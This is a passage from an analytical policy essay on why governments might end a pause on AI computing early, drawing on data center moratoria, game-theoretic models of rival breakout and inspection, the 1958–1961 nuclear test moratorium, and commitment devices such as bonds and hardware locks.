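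That first permit came 139 days after the moratorium ended, a wait slightly longer than the moratorium had lasted. Companies called this period the "permitorium". Landrieu kept blocking the nominee until mid-November to get permits issued. In 2011, Louisiana's other senator, David Vitter, held up a pay raise of nearly $20,000 for Salazar and demanded six deepwater exploration permits a month.

Pressure probably affected the timing of the announcement much more than it affected the drilling. No company got a permit until 90 days after the moratorium's original end date, and permits would have come quickly if Salazar had simply given in. He could give the senators a formal end to the moratorium because his department still controlled each permit and could wait for the containment systems.

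A hardware lock would make this kind of maneuver harder for a government. Under Buterin's design, the three signatures restart every machine at once, so officials who declared the halt over would need a separate permit system to reopen data centers one by one as their owners met safety conditions.

### Texas

Texas had two data center pauses in 2026, and some news stories treated them as one. On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centers seeking to connect to the state's power grid. The same day, ERCOT, the grid operator, stopped approving connections for data centers of 75 megawatts or more. On September 21, Abbott told the state environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data center projects.

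According to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*, only the permit pause ended in November. Governor Abbott's office notified the regulator on Friday, November 13, and the regulator was issuing permits again by Monday. No notice ending the grid pause had appeared by November 28. Abbott had lost re-election on November 3 to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals paused until the legislature passed new laws. She takes office on January 19.

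The official reason for the restart was that ERCOT had finished gathering information about the projects' effects on nearby communities. It had answers from 93 percent of 465 projects by November 5, enough for what it called "a statistically meaningful analysis", according to KRWG's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026). But Abbott's September directive, as quoted in Holland & Knight's *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Environmental Permitting* (2026), had ordered the pause to last "until ERCOT completes its review".

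ERCOT still had to write its reports, which were due on December 10. It had been aiming for December since the summer (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*). The regulator restarted more than three weeks before Abbott's condition was due to be met, and before the findings meant to guide its decisions were public.

#### The evidence of lobbying

Donors with ties to data centers have given Abbott's campaign about $9 million since July 2025, roughly 13 percent of what he raised, according to The Texas Tribune's *Greg Abbott raked in $9 million from data center-related donors* (2026). He received $2.8 million of that after announcing the August pause, his largest monthly sum from the industry in that election cycle. People and firms that develop, own or operate data centers gave $4.9 million of the total. The Tribune also counted many donors with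 indirect links, such as investors in technology companies.

KERA News reported in *Gov. Greg Abbott touts tech company cooperation, following Trump criticism* (2026) that President Trump also called the Texas policy "a mistake", while Meta, Google, OpenAI and Amazon said they would meet Abbott's demands on power and water. The Texas lobbying team at the law firm Holland & Knight set up a trade association to give data center companies a coordinated voice.

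None of this shows that lobbying ended the pause. Abbott tightened his policy in September, after receiving the largest donations, and reopened permits only after losing an election despite the money. Jim Henson, a political scientist at the University of Texas, told the Tribune that companies were paying to take part in the negotiations that would follow. Kern cites a Politico report that the first permit appears to have gone to SpaceX, for a $24 billion project. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, had given Abbott $500,000, but that doesn't establish why his company came first.

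The dates fit a simpler explanation. Abbott had courted data centers for years, then turned on them in an election year when rural voters were angry. After he lost, he had less reason to please those voters and could return to his earlier view. This would be a shift in the government's priorities, as in the earlier example, except that it came when pressure from voters ended instead of when pressure from owners grew. But a governor who only wanted to help the industry would presumably also have tried to lift the grid pause, which matters more to most of the waiting projects.

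Elections may therefore weaken a halt even when the winner supports it. Hinojosa's inauguration comes 77 days after Abbott's defeat. During such a period, an outgoing leader can undo a policy without facing voters, and companies can hurry to act before the next leader takes office. *Texas lifts freeze on 1,800+ data center projects in Greg Abbott U-turn*, a Tom's Hardware article, cites Financial Times reporting that builders were rushing to get approvals before January. Under a soft pause, 77 days might be long enough to finish a training run that the next government would have forbidden.

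An early restart can also backfire on the companies that benefit from it. Analysts at TD Cowen, an investment bank, expected the new permits to increase pressure on Hinojosa to take a firm line, CNA reported in *Texas resumes issuing data center air permits, regulator says*.

In October, before the permit pause ended, two environmental groups noticed that the regulator was still clearing some construction permits for data centers. Officials suspended 17 permits and shut down the automated filing system that had let projects through. Because that system was still running during the pause, the permits could have gone through without any lobbying.

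### New York and the popularity of pauses

New York is the best evidence against the idea that when a policy's losses fall heavily on a few groups, those groups usually win. In May 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul said she was not considering an outright moratorium and did not want to be "inhospitable" to a growing industry. In July, she imposed a one-year moratorium on new data centers that can draw at least 50 megawatts. She then made it a centerpiece of her re-election campaign, as WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* describes. Her opponent, Bruce Blakeman, attacked it as hostile to business.

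Voters supported the year-long moratorium by two to one in an August poll from Siena University. In September, 63 percent said they would not want a data center near their part of the state after it expired. Public pressure is therefore unlikely to end the moratorium early.

However, few of these people cared much. Only 2 percent of likely voters called AI data centers their most important issue in the race, compared with 22 percent for the economy. Olson would expect such broad, shallow support to lose to a determined industry once the campaign ended.

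In New York, the industry had little reason to fight hard. The state legislature had passed a stricter bill, which covered sites of 20 megawatts or more and required them to produce their own energy. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, backed Hochul's version as the moderate choice. The companies could also build elsewhere. According to a technology executive quoted by ITPro, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan calculated that a one-year moratorium in one state delays AI progress by hours. Under a worldwide halt, the companies would have neither a milder version to back nor anywhere else to build.

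Local pauses can also outlast their original terms. The Baltimore County Council in Maryland voted to extend its moratorium through 2027, according to CBS News' *Moore signs executive order establishing Maryland's data center policy*. Hill County, Texas, by contrast, repealed its pause soon after a developer sued.

On November 17, even Loudoun County's supervisors voted 7–1, with one abstention, for a pause on data center applications that is backdated to September 15 and lasts until September 2027, as ServerNews' *Округ Лаудон в «Аллее дата-центров» ввёл годовой мораторий на подачу заявок* reports. An industry coalition had reminded them of the $1.3 billion in taxes and warned of legal action, according to FOX 5 DC's *Loudoun County leaders approve 10-month pause on data center applications*.

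Loudoun County's pause is limited. The supervisors postponed final votes that could affect 33 applications, but developers can keep applying, staff can keep reviewing, and one large tax district is exempt, according to Business News This Week's *Northern Virginia's Data Centre Boom Faces Power and Planning Challenges* (2026). Within days, a developer sued over an application that the county had rejected before the pause. That suit and a similar one from another company claim a total of $344 million, according to FOX 5 DC's *Two companies sue Loudoun County over denied data center and substation applications*.

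Loudoun's vote shows that a county can depend heavily on an industry without supporting it. Some supervisors and residents already saw the dependence as a danger. The Loudoun Coalition lists stopping this dependence from growing as a goal of the county's budget strategy, and says the board recognizes that the building boom will end. A county with that view has as much reason to keep its existing data centers running while it finds other revenue as it has to want fewer new ones.

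### From blocking new sites to shutting running ones

None of the pauses in Texas, New York, Maryland or Loudoun switched off a running data center. Supporters could block new buildings without giving up existing tax revenue, and no AI user lost a service. Pollsters asked about sites like these, so their results provide little evidence about whether the same voters would accept a soft pause.

A Loudoun supervisor who blocks a proposed data center gives up revenue the county has never spent, but one who supports shutting down existing data centers has to plan for losing up to 45 percent of local tax revenue. If the property tax rate had to return to its 2012 level, the owner of an $800,000 house would pay an extra $3,840 a year. Many ordinary households therefore have a stake large enough to notice, which members of Olson's scattered majority usually lack.

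Some of the support for banning new sites would carry over to a halt. A halt would bring immediate relief to neighbors who complain about noise and water use, whereas a ban on new sites only keeps those problems from getting worse. Loudoun's data centers draw at least 3 gigawatts at all times, and some of that power would become available to others. Electricity bills might not fall, though, because utilities would still have to pay for lines and power plants they had built for customers who no longer used them.

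Voters who opposed data centers in 2026 objected mostly to electricity costs, water use and the loss of land. A government would order a soft pause because it feared AI itself, probably after an event that had frightened people who never thought about data centers. That fear could bring in new supporters, but they might leave as memory of the event faded, while a family with higher taxes would be reminded of the pause every year.

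The drilling moratorium resembles a soft pause more than any of the building bans do, because it idled finished machines and their crews. Louisiana began fighting it within weeks, before most of the predicted job losses could have occurred. Yet oil kept flowing from existing wells. If the government had closed those too, Louisiana would have lost royalties and refinery work, and the senators would have had allies in every state, because people everywhere buy gasoline.

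Host regions would probably be divided at first, with some residents glad of the quiet and others frightened by forecasts. Counties like Loudoun would suffer the main fiscal damage in the second year, when old equipment had lost much of its taxable value and they had to write a budget without that tax revenue. A one-year halt could end before then, but a two-year halt would have to last through that budget, and county officials would know the numbers months in advance.

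## Fear that a rival will restart first

Even if a government covered every owner's debts and every county's lost taxes, it could still end a halt because it thought, without proof, that another country was about to restart. A breakout is a return to AI development by one party, openly or in secret, while the others are still pausing. A government might respond to an actual breakout, restarting after inspectors find a rival's data center running. It might also restart because it expects inspectors to find one by spring, even though every machine in the rival country may still be off.

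Whether a government's restart counts as a failure depends partly on whether its rival has already restarted or is only expected to. Any sensible plan for a joint halt lets one party leave once another has left, so the people who planned the halt would also restart if the rival had. A restart based on a forecast is harder to judge. The government may have new evidence, such as the rival rehiring data center staff, or it may have learned nothing new since the halt began and only grown more nervous.

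### When doubt is enough

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) for the research organization RAND, describes two countries that each choose between a normal pace of development and a faster one that neglects safety. The first to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can substitute for human thinking in most work, gets a benefit A, and the other gets a smaller benefit B. If either country hurries, both suffer a loss c from the added danger. Countries at the same pace have equal chances of being first. If only one hurries, the other's chance of being first is x, which is less than half.

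Hurrying raises a country's expected benefit by (0.5 − x)(A − B), whatever the rival does. If the rival holds back, hurrying also creates a danger, with expected harm c to the country. If the rival hurries too, the danger exists anyway and the country adds nothing to it. When the gain is larger than c, both countries hurry regardless of what they expect from each other. When c is larger, each does best by copying the other, so they may settle on either restraint or a race.

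The same reasoning applies to a pause, with restarting in place of hurrying. Suppose being first is worth 10, being second is worth 2, x is 0.25 and c is 3. Restarting then gains a country 0.25 × (10 − 2) = 2. If its government is sure the rival will keep pausing, it expects restarting to add 3 in danger, for a net loss of 1. But if it thinks the rival will restart with probability q, it expects its own restart to add only 3(1 − q) in danger, so it restarts once q is above one third. If c were 10, q would have to be above 80 percent.

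A government that puts the risk at 40 percent would therefore end a pause that both countries prefer to a race. A rival that knows about those doubts can be sure of the restart and will restart too, so the pause can end even if neither country wants a breakout. In every game Abraham and colleagues analyzed, a country that believes its rival will accelerate wants to accelerate as well.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, worked out when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interest. In their model, two states each choose once whether to race or pause. A racing state that wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI, which harms both states. A state that pauses takes no such risk but is less likely to win. Their formulas give the following thresholds for evenly matched states. Each threshold is the harm from losing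 control, as a multiple of the benefit of winning safely, above which a state prefers to pause.

| Kind of contest | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little technical uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more technical uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser still gets 30 percent of the benefit, little uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the contest in the top row, both states race if losing control is less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If it is more than 8.9 times as bad, both pause, even if they distrust each other completely. Between those values, each pauses only if it expects the other to, so doubt about the rival can end a pause.

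A large lead gives the two states different incentives to pause. If the leader would win 88 percent of the time when both move at the same pace, it prefers to pause as long as its rival does too. The laggard keeps racing unless losing control is at least about 3.6 times as bad as winning is good, because its only real chance of winning is to advance while the leader is paused.

Anyone who takes human extinction seriously would judge the harm to be far more than nine times the benefit, so in this model the main obstacle to a pause is that governments don't believe in the danger. Roussel and colleagues think that belief is spreading, and cite opinion polls, statements by researchers and the safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. None of these has yet required a government to give up anything like a year of computing. Their preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of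 the seven authors have ties to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The model also has each state choose only once, so it can explain why a state would begin a pause but not why it would still be pausing in month 15.

A forum post, *Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, argues that fear of secret cheating is enough to rule out a pause, however dangerous AI is. Since nobody can know the probability that a rival will cheat, a government should compare the worst regret each choice could bring. A government that pauses could be subordinate forever if its rival secretly wins, while one that cheats and is caught would suffer sanctions or military strikes, which are bad but finite. The post therefore concludes that the government should cheat.

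One reader replied that a cheater may lose too, because uncontrolled AI could leave no human winners. The post's author conceded that cheating would then be a gamble, but maintained that nobody could verify a pause anyway, since a rival can claim that its computers are doing safety research. The reader's objection remains strong because, if cheating can end in extinction, its worst regret is no longer a finite penalty and the comparison no longer favors cheating. The author's answer is also weaker against a soft pause, in which a rival's machines should not be running for any purpose.

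### The price of a credible pause

Gan adds inspectors and the passage of time. In his agreement game, a leading country and a follower six months behind have both stopped developing stronger AI, and each can secretly start again. A country's payoff depends on what both do:

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 2.5 (cooperation) | 0.6 (waiting while the rival advances) |
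| Country advances | 3.2 (successful breakout) | 1.0 (open race) |

These payoffs come from assumed inputs. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and control of the future is worth 4, split equally between the two unless one breaks out successfully. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. Without inspections, each country does better by advancing whatever the other does, so both advance and each gets 1.0.

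Inspections change this if they find a secret program in time. The response window is how long a country has to answer a breakout before it loses its position. If inspectors discover the program within the window, the other country restarts and the cheater gets only 1.0. If they don't, the cheater gets 3.2. With m findings a month on average and a window of w months, the chance of discovery in time is 1 − e<sup>−mw</sup>. Cheating stops being worthwhile when

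m ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] / w ≈ 0.383 / w.

With a 12-month window, m has to be about 0.032 per month. At that rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a secret program and would catch only 32 percent of cheaters in time. That is enough to deter a country that compares expected payoffs, because the expected payoff from cheating would be 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as from cooperating.

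The inspections may not be enough to reassure the other country, which knows that an attempted breakout would succeed about two times in three. To cut that chance to one in ten, the inspectors would need to average about 0.19 findings a month.

Neither country would agree to that. In the game, inspections reduce each country's payoff by 27m, and cooperating yields only 1.5 more than racing, so the highest m either will accept is 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Setting this limit equal to 0.383/w gives a window of 6.89 months. If the window is shorter, the inspections needed to deter cheating reduce each country's payoff by more than cooperating adds.

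### Why the window shrinks

Suppose the follower breaks out of the halt on the first day. It catches up quickly at first because it can borrow the leader's ideas, which supply 81 percent of its early progress. As the gap narrows, the follower has less to borrow, so a six-month gap takes 12 months to close.

Neither country's AI improves during the pause, but Gan assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months. A trailing country that breaks the pause in the second year therefore has more chips than one that breaks it earlier, and needs less time to reach the level at which the leader paused.

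| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time, in months | Findings a month needed to deter it | Value of cooperating after paying for inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The window falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, paying for adequate inspections leaves each country with less than the 1.0 it would get from racing. A one-year pause would end well before then, but a two-year pause would run past it, and Plan A's pause from 2035 is supposed to last five years.

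The date depends heavily on what inspections cost. At half the cost, cooperation is supportable through month 31.8 of a planned 36-month pause, after which the scheduled restart would come before a breakout could succeed. At double the cost, the countries would need a window of 13.8 months, which they don't have even on the first day. If both countries also do the same amount of safety research and let inspectors check it, cooperation becomes more valuable and the date moves to month 25.5. (Any delay in getting the machines running again shortens the window.)

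A closer rival would need less time to catch up. A follower with as much compute as the leader, but six months behind, would take 4.4 months if it restarted first. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much inspection as in the main example, so the agreement can't begin at the standard inspection cost, but it can at half that cost.

If the two countries are equal in capability as well, a secret program puts one of them ahead immediately. No amount of inspection can deter such a program if a slight lead is decisive. If a lead must equal 12 months of full-speed progress to be decisive, cooperation lasts until month 12.4, but if six months is enough, cooperation never starts.

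Gan presents all this as an illustration and writes that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control. The direction of the effect is more believable than the dates, since more chips should make a breakout faster under almost any assumptions. In his example, the follower passes the frozen leader during the pause, but the leader still reaches the most advanced AI first after it restarts. The 18.9-month limit therefore applies only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because a country could use it to attack.

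The threat to restart also has to be believable. With the payoffs above, a country that discovers cheating prefers racing (1.0) to waiting (0.6). But the scenario he takes his danger estimates from is much grimmer than the game, with an 80 percent chance of catastrophe if both countries race from the start. At that level of danger, the leader would rather keep waiting than join the race, and a follower that knows this has no reason to fear being caught by inspectors. Safety research gradually makes a race less dangerous, so the threat becomes believable after 6.1 months, but the agreement then works only until month 10.4.

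### If the machines are idle

A soft pause would give owners much less reason to buy chips. If the stock of chips stopped growing, a breakout in month 20 could use no more chips than one in month 1, and the window would stop shrinking. Gan calculates that halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens its catch-up time from 12 to 13.3 months. Setting growth to zero in his equations gives about 15 months, whenever the breakout happened during the pause.

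But the stock of chips can keep growing while the machines are off. Even a chip in a warehouse adds to a country's ability to break out if someone could plug it in. Owners who keep buying chips because they expect an early restart would therefore shorten the window as well as raise the cost of the halt. To keep the window from shrinking, governments would have to stop deliveries of new chips or store them somewhere that no single country controls.

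A soft pause would also leave a secret program with fewer chips. Suppose a follower hides 1.5 percent of its compute, the share that investigators would miss by Plan A's estimate. In Gan's equations, a quarter of the compute gives half the research speed, so 1.5 percent gives about an eighth. The follower would then need about 33 months to reach the leader's frozen level, longer than the soft pause would last. The real time would probably be longer still, because in the equations the follower absorbs the leader's ideas without using any compute. A government that managed to unlock all its machines would be much more dangerous, but also much easier to notice.

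The drawback is that idling the machines makes cooperation less valuable, which gives countries more reason to break out. The game sets the loss from pausing at 0.2, but a soft pause would also deprive each country of the AI services it already uses. If the loss were 0.5, the countries would need a response window of 13.6 months for an agreement to work. If it were 0.8, the same as the loss from developing AI, they would need nearly 27 months. Freezing compute gives countries longer to respond to a breakout, but the follower's catch-up time is still only about 15 months. The halt would also slow safety research, which in the model runs at half its normal speed without dedicated compute.

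### When faster detection makes waiting attractive

In Gan's game, faster detection helps as long as it is cheap. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts with a race instead of a pause and reaches a less encouraging result. Two firms (or countries) advance their technology at a steady speed until each chooses to stop, and a firm that stops can't start again. Every advance risks a disaster that wipes out both firms' profits, and the danger ends only when both have stopped. Once the danger is high enough, each firm wants to stop if the other does, but neither wants to stop first.

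If the firms see each other's decisions immediately and each knows that the other is rational, the race ends. Each firm would eventually prefer to stop even if its rival's technology stood still. At that point, a firm that stops knows that its rival will see it stop and have no reason to continue alone.

If news of a stop arrives after a random delay, a firm that stops loses business to its advancing rival and still faces the risk of disaster until the rival hears of the stop. If the delay is long enough, both firms may race until disaster strikes, since neither gains by stopping alone. In one worked example, where disaster would come after one period on average, this can happen only if the news takes more than 15 periods on average. Even very slow news is therefore enough to end the race when each firm trusts the other to be rational.

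The results change if each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. Rational firms can still coordinate by stopping on the same date, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows. Faster detection helps a firm that stops first, because a rational rival learns about it sooner and follows. But it makes a shared date harder to keep, because each firm is tempted to continue past the date until it confirms that the other has stopped. With faster detection, a firm loses less by waiting for that confirmation. If both firms wait, neither stops.

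In the same example, suppose each firm thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational:

| Average delay before news of a stop arrives | What rational firms do |
|---|---|
| More than about 2.3 periods | They may stop together, or race until disaster |
| Between about 0.6 and 2.3 periods | They always race until disaster |
| Less than about 0.6 periods | Stopping first becomes worthwhile, so at least partial coordination follows |

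Improving a slow detection system could therefore make things worse before making them better. The rates in the example are invented, so they don't show where real inspections of data centers would fall. The result also concerns how firms enter a pause, and Fudenberg and Koh leave for later work the problem of firms that can restart.

Buterin's lock would largely avoid this problem at the start of a halt, because it would stop every locked machine at once and nobody would have to stop first. The problem would return if a false alarm led two countries to bypass the lock and restart. Each might then want to halt again, but would wait for proof that the other had stopped.

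### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958–1961

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union once stopped testing nuclear weapons for almost three years without an inspection agreement. The Soviet Union announced a unilateral halt in March 1958, which put Washington under great political pressure, according to the National Security Archive. The United States and Britain stopped at the end of October, after the Americans had hurried through a last series of small tests in Nevada. The two countries committed to stopping for one year, provided that their instruments detected no Soviet explosions, TIME reported.

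The two governments later extended the halt to the end of 1959. The Soviet Union responded that it would not test until somebody else did. TIME pointed out that the Americans then had to choose between keeping the halt and taking the blame for ending it.

American officials had good reason to worry about Soviet cheating. New calculations showed that existing instruments could not reliably detect underground explosions smaller than about 20 kilotons, roughly the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The testing halt was also delaying a smaller warhead for the Minuteman missile. TIME reported that the administration planned to move quietly toward new tests in 1960 unless the Soviets made concessions. On December 29, 1959, Eisenhower declared the United States "free to resume" testing but promised to announce any resumption in advance (*Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*).

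Five days later, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev pledged not to test unless the Western countries did. France, which had not joined the halt, exploded its first bomb in February 1960, but neither superpower resumed. On August 31, 1961, Khrushchev announced that the Soviet Union was abandoning the moratorium after 34 months, and it tested a bomb in the atmosphere the next day, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive.

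The Soviet Union tested more than 40 weapons in two months. Kennedy (1962) told Americans that it had been preparing in secret for many months while its diplomats negotiated in Geneva. The United States resumed underground tests within about two weeks of the first Soviet test. According to N.Z.P.A.-Reuter's *"Test Or Treaty" Offer* (1962), Kennedy announced in March 1962 that atmospheric tests would begin in late April, once preparations were complete. By then, nearly eight months would have passed since the first Soviet test.

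For 20 months after Eisenhower's statement, the Americans didn't resume testing, even though they feared secret tests, were no longer bound by a promise and wanted new warheads. Their fear weakened the moratorium but didn't end it. They probably held back partly because the country that tested first would have looked like the aggressor, which Gan's payoffs leave out. A government that restarted AI first might look like the aggressor too, especially if the public still remembered why the halt began.

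The nuclear test moratorium also had advantages that a halt of AI computing would lack. Large explosions are hard to hide, so the largest violations were the easiest to detect. Test sites earn no money, so no lender was pressing either government to reopen them. But a few undetected underground tests might have mattered more than a few hidden AI chips would during a short halt.

The Americans missed the preparation for the restart. A country that is ready to restart gains months on one that has let its staff and equipment go, even if everyone notices the restart on the first day. Kennedy (1963) drew this lesson in *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada*. He postponed some tests during new treaty talks but kept the country ready to resume at any time, and he ruled out another indefinite moratorium.

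During an AI halt, a government that keeps its data centers staffed can respond quickly if a rival restarts, which should discourage the rival from doing so. But the rival will see preparations like those the Soviet Union made before it resumed nuclear testing in 1961, and may conclude that it has to restart first.

### Anthropic's pledge

Rivalry can also prevent a pause from starting. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh use Amodei's remarks to introduce their model.

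A month later, Anthropic changed its own pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The pledge was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions the company will take as its AI becomes more capable. Under a new version of the policy that took effect on February 24, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

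Anthropic had promised to stop on its own, so there was no joint pause for a competitor to break. The new condition addresses what others would do during Anthropic's pause. A company with a long lead can stop for a while without being overtaken. In Gan's model, the leader could halt alone for 12 months before the follower caught up. But if every company adopted the same condition, only one with a clear lead would ever pause. If no company had a clear lead, all would continue, however badly their safety tests went.

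It is hard to say whether this was a case of time inconsistency. Anthropic could have foreseen strong competitors when it made the original pledge, which suggests that the pledge looked less attractive as the time to honor it approached. But the company may also have learned that governments and competitors were less willing to restrain themselves than it had hoped. Since a pause would cost it revenue, outsiders can't easily tell concern about rivals from concern about money.

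One argument, which Strotz would have recognized, is that a company should replace a promise it would break with a weaker one it might keep. Anthropic could not easily have bound itself to the stronger promise, because it writes its own policy and can change it.

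## Commitment devices: making an early restart costly or difficult

Anthropic could rewrite its pledge because no outsider held anything the company would lose by doing so. A commitment device is an arrangement a planner makes in advance so that changing course later will be costly, slow or impossible.

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) describes a man who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At any higher price, he would gain less than $4,000 from the purchase and lose $5,000 on the bet, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The bet helps the buyer only if the seller knows about it. A government that wants owners to stop ordering chips would likewise have to bind itself publicly.

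Schelling also saw that the seller could defeat the device by offering the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet, since the third party collects nothing if the buyer sticks to $16,000. Betting with many people would make it harder for the seller to buy them all off.

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering toward them. In the *Preface and Acknowledgments* to a book on such self-binding, the political theorist Elster (2000) writes that he once thought constitutions were mainly a way for people to bind themselves. Then the historian Jens Arup Seip told him that in politics people "never try to bind themselves, only to bind others". Elster finds this too stark but closer to the truth than his earlier view, and he points out that Ulysses also restricted his rowers by putting wax in their ears. A government that orders a halt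 shortly before an election it expects to lose would mostly be binding its successor, so it would need to answer the charge that its commitment device overrules the voters.

### Five kinds of device

Schelling later listed tricks for self-control, which Stafforini reproduces in *Category Archives*. A smoker can promise to give $100 to a political candidate he despises each time he smokes a cigarette without a day's notice. A drinker can give his car keys to a friend or throw them into the dark. Governments have their own versions of these tricks, and they can also set rules for how many votes a decision needs, which a single person can't do.

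| Device | Example in a halt | Pressure it resists best | Who could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for exit | Government forfeits a bond if it restarts early | Owners, lenders and host regions | Whoever holds the bond |
| Delegation | Only an independent agency can order a restart | Elections and impatience | Legislature that created the agency |
| Higher voting threshold | Two-thirds of the legislature must approve a restart | Narrow changes of majority | Simple majority, unless the constitution protects the rule |
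| Treaty with notice | Members must wait some months before leaving | Sudden alarm | Any member willing to wait |
| Physical control | Locks in the hardware | Domestic pressure of every kind | States that control the keys or can replace the chips |

Delegating the pause to an agency helps only if the agency has different incentives from the government. Schelling's example is an insurance company, which can threaten to go to court more convincingly than its client can because it has to protect its reputation in later cases. The agency's staff would need a similar reason to keep the pause in place. If they expected their next jobs to be at AI companies, delegation would change little.

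A rule that requires a supermajority needs to be at least as hard to change or override as it is to satisfy. Britain's Fixed-term Parliaments Act of 2011 required two-thirds of the House of Commons to vote for an early election. In autumn 2019 Boris Johnson's government repeatedly failed to get that many votes, then passed a one-off law by simple majority that set an election date. People have long admired rules that rulers cannot change. Elster's *Ulysses Unbound* (online edition, 2009), in its chapter on constitutions, quotes Spinoza on the kings of Persia, who were worshipped as gods but could not repeal an established law. Few modern countries could add a rule like that to their constitutions in time for an emergency.

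A notice period gives a frightened government time to calm down. Schelling recommends "requiring notice before relapse, with notice subject to withdrawal". In March 1993 North Korea gave the required three months' notice that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the notice in June with one day left. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and had only that one day of notice left to serve. This gave diplomats almost no time, so a treaty for a halt should require the full notice period again if a government suspends or withdraws its notice and later decides to leave. A notice period does little against pressure from lenders, because interest keeps falling due while the government waits.

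### How large a bond would have to be

In the 20-month example, a government whose weight on costs has risen to 1.25 values the costs of the last eight months at 36.5 units and the benefits at 32, so it gains 4.5 units by ending the halt after month 12. It would continue the halt if ending it meant forfeiting a bond whose loss it valued at more than 4.5 units.

It is safer to assume that the bond must be 4.5. A bond of 3.6 would be enough if the government gave the forfeited money the same weight as any other cost, 1.25. But lobbying by owners may have raised the weight on the owners' losses alone, and the bond would come from taxpayers, so the forfeited money may not get that higher weight.

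The government has less to gain from quitting as the end approaches. After month 16 it would gain 3.25 units, and after month 19 only 1, so the holder could return part of the bond along the way. The harder problem is that nobody knows how much weight a later government will put on costs, and the required bond grows quickly with that weight:

| Weight on costs | Last month of the halt without a bond | Bond needed to reach month 20 |
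|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 12 | 4.5 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 14.35 |
| 2 | Ends at once | 42 |

Present bias calls for a much smaller bond. The government that failed to foresee its own lapses gave up in month 17, when continuing felt 0.26 units worse than stopping. The difference rises to 0.8 in month 20, so any bond above 0.8 keeps that government in the halt to the end. The same bond also works for a government that does foresee its lapses, since it can now count on itself to finish. Either government must lose the money on the day it quits, however. Both discount anything in the future by a fifth, so if the loss were due next year, the bond would have to exceed 1.

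None of these sums would restrain a government that expected a rival to take control of the future. If inspectors had confirmed a breakout, the bond should not restrain the government anyway, and the bond's terms would have to require a refund.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers a similar bond as a way for the United States to convince its rivals that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The United States could place assets with a third party and forfeit them if it broke its word. But it might wait until it got the assets back and break its word the next day. Powerful AI might also make it so rich that it would hardly miss a sum that looks enormous today, or so strong that it could seize the assets. To keep the stake valuable, the paper suggests increasing the deposit as the economy grows or depositing something that AI cannot make more plentiful,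 such as prized historical artifacts.

A halt would ease some of these problems, because the machines that might make a country rich and strong would be off. But a bond fixed on day one could still become too small to deter a restart, because the more valuable AI looks, the more a government would gain from restarting.

Patell and Guest also consider chips as the deposit. The United States could keep many of its chips in a country where it has little control and use them remotely, knowing that the host could seize or destroy them. During a soft pause nobody would use the chips, so the government would risk only their value after the restart, which falls as they age. The host could also use the chips for its own breakout.

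A large upfront payment would not substitute for a bond, because it would be a sunk cost. Patell and Guest point out that even a state that planned to break its word would pay it.

Who gets the forfeited money also matters. If it went to the owners of the machines, they would campaign even harder for an early restart. If it went to a rival government, that government would profit from frightening the other into leaving. A neutral holder could still agree to hand the money back, like the third party in the house example. Schelling imagined institutions that would specialize in holding such claims and whose business would depend on a reputation for never renegotiating.

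A government's reputation can also serve as a bond, and may have helped keep the United States from resuming nuclear tests first in 1960. Patell and Guest doubt it would be enough for their purpose. Voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country seems to gain from it.

### The weekly signatures

Buterin's lock combines delegation, a unanimity rule and physical control, so a government that changes its mind cannot restart its own data centers. Their owners would have to lobby three international bodies instead of one finance minister.

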